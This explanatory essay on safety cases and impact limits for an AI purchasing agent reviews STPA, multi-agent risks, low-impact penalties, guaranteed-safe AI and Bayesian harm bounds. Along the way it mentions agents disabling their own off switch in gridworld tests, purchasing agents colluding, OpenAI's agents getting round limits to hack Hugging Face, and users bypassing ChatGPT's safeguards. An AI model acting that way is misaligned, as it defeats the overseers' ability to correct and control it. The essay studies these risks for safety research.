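Twenty domains form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. In total, they form 1,048,555 combinations of two or more domains, far too many for any team to study.

Most combinations of domains need no study. For example, what the agent does about parking permits is unlikely to affect anything that the case for blood tests relies on. The teams can also take each assumption in each case and ask which other domains could make it false, instead of going through the combinations one at a time. If each of the 20 cases lists five assumptions, checking all 100 against the 19 other domains takes 1,900 questions. At five minutes a question, one person could finish in about a month.

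That person would probably have missed the boxes. The table above includes an assumption about box size only because the example needed one. A real ward team probably wouldn't have written it down, because the boxes had always been the same size. Heating and wound dressings look unrelated, but heating can affect the dressings if they are stored next to a boiler, so a team can dismiss a pair of domains only if it knows what each one relies on.

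Checking pairs of changes can also miss problems that arise only when three changes are combined. Suppose a hospital uses 10 boxes a day, and a daily delivery tops its stock up to 100. The agent then makes a change in each of three domains. In purchasing, it lowers the top-up level to 50 boxes. In theatre scheduling, it fits more operations into the same days, which raises use to 20 boxes a day. In transport, it reduces deliveries to one every four days.

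| Changes made | Boxes used between deliveries | Boxes in stock after a delivery | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and theatres | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Purchasing and transport | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Theatres and transport | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| All three | 80 | 50 | No |

Each change is safe alone, and so is every pair, but with all three the hospital runs out of stock halfway through the third day. An engineer who already suspected the stock level would find this in minutes, because all three changes affect that level. Without that suspicion, the engineer would have to search through combinations of three changes.

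The 20 domains also share the same agent. McDermid and colleagues warn about common cause failures, in which one underlying fault disables several supposedly separate things. If two domains each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing that day is one in a million. If a single flaw in the model causes both failures, the chance can be as high as one in 1,000. Twenty separate safety cases would not show this dependence unless someone compared them.

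It isn't clear whose job that comparison would be. McDermid and colleagues point out that a shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks outside shipping. They ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport went wrong in the same way at the same time. They suggest that national AI regulators handle such risks, and that each domain's regulators report to them anything that might spread. Inside the hospital group, a senior safety engineer with access to all 20 cases could do the same job.

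### Accidents in which nothing fails

The boxes, the trolleys and the nurses all worked properly. Leveson has argued for decades, most fully in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, that many accidents happen even though every part works properly. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs unfolded during the descent and jolted the sensors meant to detect the ground, which then gave a false signal. Engineers knew that the sensors did this. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

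Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and list Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the 2008 banking collapse among accidents that involved them. They often trace such failures to a system boundary that includes the machine and its operators but leaves out the wider organisation and society.

Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the nurse a verbal instruction and write the prescription later. An AI system that always required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure, but it could delay treatment for the patients who need it fastest.

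Leveson's method for finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods usually start from a part and ask what happens if it breaks. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
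3. For each instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
4. They work out how each of these could come about, including cases in which every part works.

In the third step for the purchasing agent, the analysts would consider the instruction "move the orders to another supplier". If the agent gave it too quickly, the old supplier would have no time to find other customers. In the fourth step, they would ask why the agent might do that, and the diagram would show missing feedback even though nothing had broken. The agent gets prices and delivery times from suppliers but nothing about their finances, and it gets nothing from the wards about how nurses use the product.

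There is some evidence that this works for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors prescription drugs and to a face-recognition system for criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Finding new hazards doesn't show how many remain, and STPA still begins with a list of losses that people write. If the analysts list "patients in our group go without supplies" as a loss, the shortage elsewhere doesn't count. Removing "in our group" would include that shortage but make the analysis much bigger.

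### Many systems, each within its own limits

Suppose the hospital group responds to the shortage by forbidding its agent to buy more than 30% of any supplier's output, and three other hospital groups have agents with the same rule. If all four agents find the same cheap supplier and each orders its full 30%, together they order 120% of what the supplier can make, even though no group's safety case has been violated.

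Something similar happened on the US stock market on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. According to the report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The trading volume rose, so the selling program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

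In assume-guarantee terms, the selling program was reasonable under the assumption that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers, and the high-frequency traders made that assumption false. Share indices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes. Many firms had programs that stopped trading after a sudden price movement, which protected each firm but left few buyers in the market. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Prices of the futures began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading in them for five seconds.

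A London trader, Navinder Sarao, broke the rules that day. He later pleaded guilty to a fraud that involved placing large orders he meant to cancel, and people still disagree about how much his orders and the selling program each contributed. But the selling program and the automatic pauses worked as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general pattern: ordinary variations in several parts of a system, each harmless alone, coincide and produce a large failure. It also mattered that the exchange ran the market as a whole, so it could observe all the trading in the contract and stop it. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The market for hospital supplies has no operator that can observe all the trading and stop it.

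*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure among interacting agents. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against the interests of the people they affect. The four purchasing agents could fail in all three ways. They might all order from the same supplier by accident, hoard stock to keep it from each other, or learn to divide the suppliers between them so that prices stay low and small hospitals get nothing. Testing one agent alone would reveal little of this, because the behaviour depends on the other agents.

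*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower version. They argue that companies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, and people gradually lose influence over them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or malfunctioning, and each replacement can be a sensible decision by somebody who wants cheaper or better work.

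This is far more speculative than an account of a market crash. It depends on how much institutions serve people because they need them, and how much because laws, votes and property rights force them to. Kulveit and colleagues expect those protections to weaken too, since a government that gets its revenue and security from machines has less to fear from its voters. Critics can reasonably answer that voters would notice and act before that happened.

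Even a mild form of this would be hard to put in a safety case. When the hospital group replaced one buyer with an agent, the effect on human influence over the economy was too small to measure, so its safety team had no reason to list it as a hazard. Every other organisation's safety team could reach the same conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over the economy, culture and government directly, which no single operator can do.

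## Limits on actions and on total impact

Each of the hospital group's safety cases rests on a list of hazards, and none of the lists included the shortage or the boxes. A team can try to do without such a list by limiting what the agent does, in the hope that any failure has small effects, or by building the agent with a penalty for any large change to the world.

### Spending caps, rate limits and amplification

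The hospital group could let the agent write only to approved suppliers, cap its spending, limit its orders per day and allow only actions that staff can reverse. The reasoning behind such limits is an inequality:

$$\text{total effect} \le B \times k$$

B is the budget, counted in pounds, orders or emails. The amplification limit, k, is the largest effect one unit of the budget can have.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose the agent takes n actions. Compare the world where it stops after one action with the world where it never starts, then the world where it stops after two with the world where it stops after one, and so on. The two worlds in each comparison differ by one action, so the difference in impact is at most k, and the n differences add up to at most n × k. The actions don't have to be independent, but k has to hold in every situation the agent can get into, including those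 created by its earlier actions. For example, reducing deliveries to one every four days was harmless until the agent had also lowered the stock level and filled the operating theatres.

The inequality works well for money. Each pound of budget moves one pound, so k is 1, and an agent that can pay out at most £10,000 a day cannot spend more than £3.65 million a year. The team doesn't need to know what the agent buys, or why. The cap must count commitments as well as payments, because a contract that costs nothing today can oblige the group to pay for five years.

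The agent can send an email without spending any of its budget, even if the email leads to large costs for others. For example, if the agent tells a manufacturer that two boxes of dressings arrived with broken seals, the manufacturer might recall the whole batch at a cost of several million pounds. The team could count emails instead, but then k would be at least several million pounds per email, with no obvious maximum, since the next email might go to a regulator. The team can't work out k from the agent's permissions, because the recipients decide how to respond.

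Those people can sometimes supply the missing limit. If the manufacturer always tests a sample before it recalls a batch, a mistaken email leads to only one laboratory test. The group could rely on that rule in its safety case, but only as an assumption about another company's procedures. The old supplier had no comparable rule for losing its largest customer.

Allowing only reversible actions has a similar weakness. Suppose staff can cancel any of the agent's orders within 30 days, but the old supplier closes its production line in the second week. Cancelling the new order restores the group's own accounts but does not reopen the line. An agent may also get round its limits, as OpenAI's agents did before they hacked Hugging Face. Caps are still worth having as a simple protection against an agent that orders 40,000 boxes by mistake, and they work even if nobody knows what the agent was trying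 to do.

### Inability arguments

A developer can also argue that a system is unable to cause a specific harm, whatever its permissions, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A sound inability argument needs no amplification limit, because the system cannot produce an email or program that would cause the harm.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise this template for putting evidence directly under the claim of no risk, with no argument connecting the two. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it is bad at hacking or because the testers gave it poor tools and too few attempts, so the developer needs an argument that rules out the second explanation.

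Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are unable to cause serious harm. By mid-2026, new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. A developer whose model can do such things has to argue from safeguards, monitoring or the model's disposition. Inability arguments still work for weaker models and for harms that remain out of reach, though each new model may invalidate them. They only suit harms that are difficult to cause even on purpose, so they don't apply to the shortage.

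### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose penalising change itself. They worry about a very powerful AI with a simple goal such as filtering spam, which it could achieve completely by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, and then forbid the next loophole, but they would never know whether they had found them all. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead have the AI maximise

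$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. The baseline is a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. That world is defined by a thought experiment in which the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means the signal gets through, and ¬X means the gas blocks it.

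Every action moves some atoms, so R has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in a possible world w, one version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

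R is the largest change that the agent makes to the probability of any one list of values. If the only measurement is whether the old supplier closes its line, and the chance of that is 5% without the agent and 60% with it, R is 0.55. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 100, moving the orders subtracts 55 points from the agent's score and adds at most one, so the agent leaves them where they are.

Unlike a spending cap, this could in principle give a limit on all effects. Doing nothing has almost no impact, so an AI that maximises U never accepts an impact so large that the penalty exceeds everything it could gain:

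$$R \le \frac{u_{\max}}{\mu}$$

Here u_max is the most the AI could gain over doing nothing. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.01, or one percentage point. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum because otherwise a large enough gain would justify any impact. The bound holds if the AI maximises U, predicts R correctly and uses measurements that cover everything people care about.

The particular formula for R also has a flaw, which is that adding measurements weakens the penalty when it was supposed to strengthen it. If we add the Shanghai closing number, sorted into 100 equally likely bands unrelated to hospital supplies, each of the two outcomes splits into 100 and the largest difference falls from 0.55 to 0.0055. The penalty is then about half a point, and the agent may well move the orders. Using half the sum of all the differences avoids this, because the result stays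 at 0.55. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one possibility, and mention that softer versions could work.

A deeper problem is that the AI calculates R from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein do this deliberately. In their example, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, the voter changes their mind, and a very close election goes the other way. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. But calculating R this way also excludes every effect the AI fails to foresee. If neither the AI nor anyone else has thought about where nurses keep boxes, the boxes add nothing to R.

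It is also hard to get such an AI to do any work. Its designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which it acts may already be dangerous. They suggest exempting the AI's output, so that R counts every impact except those of the message it sends. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but leaves the message as dangerous as before. A purchasing agent does all its work through messages, so the exemption would cover the order that led to the shortage. Naiff and Goel reviewed the proposals in this field in *Low-impact agency* (2023) and still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

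### Counting lost options

Other researchers defined impact in ways that a computer could calculate, at least in very small worlds. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts the situations that an agent can no longer bring about:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

S is the set of possible states of the world, s_t is the current state and s′_t is the baseline state. In the simplest version, ρ(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward falls by d times a weight β.

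In a simple example, an agent starts at the top left of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The direct route takes two steps but breaks the vase, while the route through the bottom row takes four steps and avoids it.

The agent can stand in any of the five other squares while the vase is whole, and in all six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. Before the vase breaks, the agent can reach all 11, since it can always break the vase later. Afterwards it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so it has lost five of the 11 states and d is about 0.45. If the agent loses one point per step, the shortcut saves two points, and the agent goes around the vase whenever β is greater than 4.4, without its designers having to specify that vases matter.

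Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation (AUP). Their agent has a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. It doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R(s, a) is now the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Q_i is the highest total score the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i afterwards, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

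In the same grid, an auxiliary goal assigns each of the 11 states a random score between 0 and 1. If we ignore time, Q is the best score still within reach. If the best state with a whole vase scores 0.9 and the best with a broken one scores 0.7, breaking the vase lowers Q by 0.2, and the penalty is λ times 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22λ. The goal gives no penalty if the highest score belongs to a state with a broken vase, which has a probability of 6/11. With five random goals, the chance that none of them penalises the breakage is (6/11)⁵, or about 5%.

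In one of their test worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough. They suggest this is because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve many others, so reducing one usually reduces the others.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error for 10,000 rounds in each of several small worlds and repeated the training 20 times. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, agents without a penalty scored 0 and agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Agents with a simpler penalty, for making the baseline state hard to get back to, also scored 0. Pushing the box in any direction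 leaves the agent on the other side of it and makes the old position unreachable, so the agent received the full penalty on either route and took the shorter one.

Turner and colleagues used five small worlds, some of them from earlier work. The agent earned 1 point for the task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for a side effect. The AUP agent in the table had 30 random goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world:

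| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

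The off switch shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables the switch keeps the ability to pursue every goal. It would have lost that ability if switched off, so AUP counts keeping it as a gain. Relative reachability in its original form counts only losses, so it doesn't penalise disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. A version of AUP that learned without the perfect model failed the off-switch test.

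Real side effects are messier, and *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test. It is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but none for green patterns, which break easily. At the end, a hidden score measures how much the positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce new cells at random.

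Wainwright and Eckersley penalised agents for every cell that differed from the start of the level. This helped a little in static levels, but agents did somewhat worse at the task. In levels with spawners, the penalty grew whatever the agent did, and agents learned to destroy the spawners. With a large enough penalty, they never completed their tasks.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, a number that a neural network had learned to compute from the screen while the agent moved at random. The table compares their agents with otherwise similar ones that had no penalty:

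| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% as many | 111% as much |

AUP reduced side effects in a game with billions of states, using an auxiliary goal that had nothing to do with green cells. But the remaining side effects were far from zero, and the agents played the same levels they had trained on. In the three tasks without spawners, penalizing any change from the start limited side effects at least as well as AUP, though those agents earned less reward. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, even though more goals help in the vase grid. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain this. When they raised the penalty far enough, the agent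 stopped moving.

### A test with language models

Researchers have rarely tried such penalties on agents built from language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did so with text adventures from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about five possible actions for usefulness. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty on an action was the total difference between its five scores and those of the most cautious action available:

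$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

This is the AUP penalty with the opinions of other models in place of auxiliary goals. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times Δ. Overman and Bayati also found a way to set λ, which earlier researchers had mostly done by trying values. After each step they change it according to what happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

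The loss ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, records how bad the chosen action was, α is the rate of loss that the operator will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. A bad action makes the system more cautious and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. They prove that the average loss after t + 1 steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value at which the system always takes the cautious action. Suppose λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.1. With a target of 5%, the guarantee is 16% after 100 steps and about 5.1% after 10,000. It holds even if somebody chooses the situations to make the system fail, provided that the cautious action is always harmless and every other action gets some penalty.

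In one game, which they played ten times for 100 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

This bound is supported by a proof and an experiment, but it limits only the long-run rate of a loss that somebody observes. In the experiment, the observer was a language model. Nobody reports the shortage at the outside hospitals to the purchasing agent's operators, so the system would record a loss of zero for the order that caused it and lower λ. The agent would become less cautious the longer its effects went unnoticed. Overman and Bayati say that their proof needs the losses to be observed and that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An operator might accept that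 5% of emails are rude, but a limit on the long-run rate of disasters could still allow one to happen.

### What the penalties miss

All of these penalties depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, ordinary change counts as damage, which is why the SafeLife agents destroyed spawners. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent's success also counts as a change. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. A purchasing agent might likewise find gloves for a ward that was about to run out, then cancel the next delivery to recreate the shortage the ward would have had without the agent.

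Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but doing nothing can be dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driver trying to minimize disruption by this measure might let go of the steering wheel. For the purchasing agent, "repeat last month's orders" would be a more sensible baseline than no orders. But someone who knows purchasing has to choose that baseline, and someone else has to choose one for theatre schedules, which is the kind of domain-by-domain work the measure was meant to avoid.

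Missing variables are a more serious problem. If the description of the vase grid recorded only the agent's position, there would be six states, all reachable before and after the vase broke, so relative reachability would give a penalty of zero. Random auxiliary goals would do no better, because they would assign scores to the same six states. The purchasing agent's description of the world consists of prices, orders and emails, and no goal defined on those depends on where nurses keep boxes. Turner and colleagues mention a related limit, that an agent may have distant effects which its auxiliary values don't reflect.

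Small effects can also add up. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate and assumes the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and little to change. Because both are on, the laser deflects the asteroid. Harms can add up in the same way, as when the four purchasing agents each took 30% of one supplier's output. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers can prevent this by making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch and have no proof that more patches won't be needed.

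A single agent can do much the same over time. If each change brings a small penalty and a slightly larger reward, nothing limits the total impact. The team could cap the sum of the penalties and switch the agent off when it reached the cap. The budget would then be measured in impact, so the amplification limit would be 1 by definition, but only for impact that the formula measures.

Auxiliary goals can still cover effects that a list of harms would omit. Suppose the hospital group gives its agent the auxiliary goal of being able to buy the product from a second supplier within a week. The old supplier's closure, an exclusive contract, or a switch to a size that only one company makes would each reduce that ability, and the team doesn't have to think of any of these in advance. Turner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that has already learned to look after vases, clean rooms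 and make widgets. With those skills as auxiliary goals, the agent incurs a penalty for anything that interferes with them, whatever the cause.

The goals need not be random, or even the group's own. The goal "a small hospital nearby can get this product within two days" would cover the shortage itself. A nurse might suggest "a full box fits on the bedside trolley" because that is how the ward works, without imagining a change of supplier. Staff may find it easier to say what they need to be able to do than to list everything that could stop them, although they will leave out some needs too.

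Someone then has to work out how an order would change each of these abilities. In the gridworlds, the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its surroundings, but the purchasing agent would have to predict what the old supplier's manager will do when she loses her largest customer.

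## Predicting effects before the system acts

Anyone who approves a large change of supplier without considering how the old supplier's manager will react implicitly predicts that her reaction won't matter. Some researchers want developers to write such predictions down and have a computer check them before the system acts.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts what an action will cause. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks a plan against both and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check. The AI that proposes the plan can remain a black box.

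The case for predicting an AI system's effects before it acts starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. Bridge builders once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

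### One order, checked in advance

Suppose each of the group's 20 hospitals uses 10 boxes of the product a day and keeps 100 in stock. The safety team specifies that no hospital may ever have less than three days' supply, which is 30 boxes. The agent plans to move its orders to the cheaper supplier.

1. The agent submits its plan to the verifier before it emails anyone.
2. The world model supplies the possible consequences. The new supplier's first delivery may be up to eight days late. The old supplier may keep its production line open, in which case an emergency order takes five days to arrive, or it may close the line.
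3. The verifier checks each combination. If the line stays open, a hospital can place an emergency order on the first day of the delay and has 50 boxes left when it arrives. If the line closes, an eight-day delay leaves only 20 boxes. The verifier rejects the plan and returns this case to the agent.
4. The agent changes the plan so that each hospital first builds up its stock to 120 boxes. The worst case now leaves 40. The verifier approves the plan, and the agent places the orders.

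Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest listing what a person might do and requiring the plan to be acceptable in every case. The world model therefore contains no probability that the manager will close the line.

The shortage still happens even though the proof is correct. The world model includes the closure of the line, but the specification covers only the group's own hospitals, so the verifier approves the plan once those hospitals have enough stock. Buying the extra stock also takes 400 boxes off the market shortly before everyone else runs short.

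The team could extend the specification to every hospital in the region. But it doesn't know how much stock the other hospitals have, so the world model would have to allow for empty shelves, and the verifier would reject every plan, even a plan to change nothing. The team could instead forbid the agent to cause a shortage that would not have happened under the previous buyer. But the manager might close the line after losing any large order, and without a probability for this, the verifier would have to reject every plan that takes much business away from her. This rule would have prevented the shortage, but under it the group could hardly ever change supplier.

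The nurses' boxes don't appear in the model. By definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification. The team would have to argue that its model does, just as it had to argue that its list of hazards was complete.

### The most cautious plausible theory

If the team wants to allow some risk, it needs probabilities, and it may not know which theory of the market to take them from. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose keeping several theories, assuming that one of them is correct without knowing which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could give a low figure even when the correct theory's estimate is high. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, but a single implausible theory could then be enough to block an action. They therefore take the highest estimate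 among the theories that the evidence still leaves plausible.

Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. If H is the harm, x the situation and proposed action, D the data and τ* the true theory, then

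$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The true chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate in the plausible set. This holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta \cdot P(\tau^*)$$

The agent acts only if the highest estimate is below some threshold. The true theory must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero, and the smaller its prior, the smaller α must be.

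Suppose the team has three theories about what happens to a supplier that loses its largest customer, and gives each a prior of one third. The harm is a closure, which we will assume always leaves some hospital short. The team looks up past cases of suppliers that lost their largest customer, and finds that none of them closed:

| Theory | Chance of closure | Probability after 3 cases | Probability after 5 cases |
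|---|---|---|---|
| New customers soon replace the old one | 1% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Most suppliers have some reserves | 8% | 43.0% | 40.7% |
| Most suppliers depend on one customer | 60% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

The team accepts a 10% chance of closure, sets δ at 5% and chooses an α of 1%, which is below the limit of 5% × 1/3, or 1.67%. After three cases, the average estimate is about 6%, so an agent that used the average would place the order. But the third theory is still in the plausible set, so the cautious estimate is 60% and the agent must wait. After five cases, the third theory drops out and the highest remaining estimate is 8%, so the agent may act. If the third theory were true, five suppliers in a row would survive only about 1% of the time, and δ allows for this kind of bad luck.

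Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data drawn from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and estimated harm. After three cases, that is the second theory, so the agent would already place the order. This bound is guaranteed only after some finite amount of data, and the proof does not establish how much.

They tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent earned rewards by pulling levers, but the machine exploded and killed the agent if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small α, the agent rejected almost every lever, so it rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it often died. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes earning less and dying more often. There were at most 1,024 candidate theories, and the true one was always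 among them.

The threshold also applies to a single action, whereas a safety case needs a limit over a period. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that takes a 10% risk of dying at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. If the purchasing agent places 100 orders a week, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, it will almost certainly cause serious harm within a year. The team would have to set a limit on the agent's total risk for the year and subtract each order's risk from it.

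### When the true theory is missing

Now suppose that none of the three theories is true, and that suppliers nearly always survive the loss of one large customer but 90% of them close if they lose two in the same month. All of the team's past cases involved a single loss. This month, another hospital group's agent has found the same cheap supplier and is about to move its orders too.

The calculation still gives 8%, and gathering more data of the same kind makes the error worse. After 63 cases without a closure, the second theory also drops out and the estimate falls to 1%, while the true risk of this order is 90%. Nothing in the data contradicts the remaining theory. Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is not among the candidates, the method can still settle on the theories closest to it, but closeness here is measured by how well a theory predicts the data. A theory that predicts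 every past case can still be wrong about the first case in which two customers leave.

The team could add a theory about simultaneous losses once somebody thought of it. It could also include a vague theory that allows almost anything, but that theory would keep the highest estimate above the threshold until the team had enough data to rule it out. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They hope that later bounds will need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, rather than a theory that describes the whole world correctly.

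The boxes raise a separate problem. This calculation defines harm as a closure, so even the true theory of suppliers would not reveal harm to the wards.

### Proofs about models

Critics' most common objection is that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification, or mathematical proof of a program's properties, to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

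Nora Ammann, who now directs the UK programme described below, accepts that the guarantees concern a model. She argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, the claim "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. The list of late deliveries and possible closures in the hospital's world model was meant to be a sound overapproximation.

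This answers the objection only for variables that the model contains. Someone has to think of temperature before they can make even a vague claim about it. "The old supplier may close" covers what the manager might do, but a prediction about suppliers, however vague, doesn't cover effects on nurses' cupboards.

Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and switches to a more conservative system when they differ. This could help with the boxes. If the model predicts that a ward will take about 10 boxes a day from the storeroom, and nurses start taking 40 at a time to keep by the beds, the monitor can detect the difference even though nobody thought about bedside storage. This works as long as the effect changes a variable that the model predicts and somebody measures. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the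 idea of useful sound models "risible" and says that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional on the model, so it makes sense to check whether the model still holds.

In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that a simple backup system could still restore safety if it took over soon. The group's backup might be to return to the old supplier, which works only while that supplier is open. A verifier enforcing this rule would have to block an order that might close the supplier's line. This would also protect the outside hospitals, although the rule doesn't mention them.

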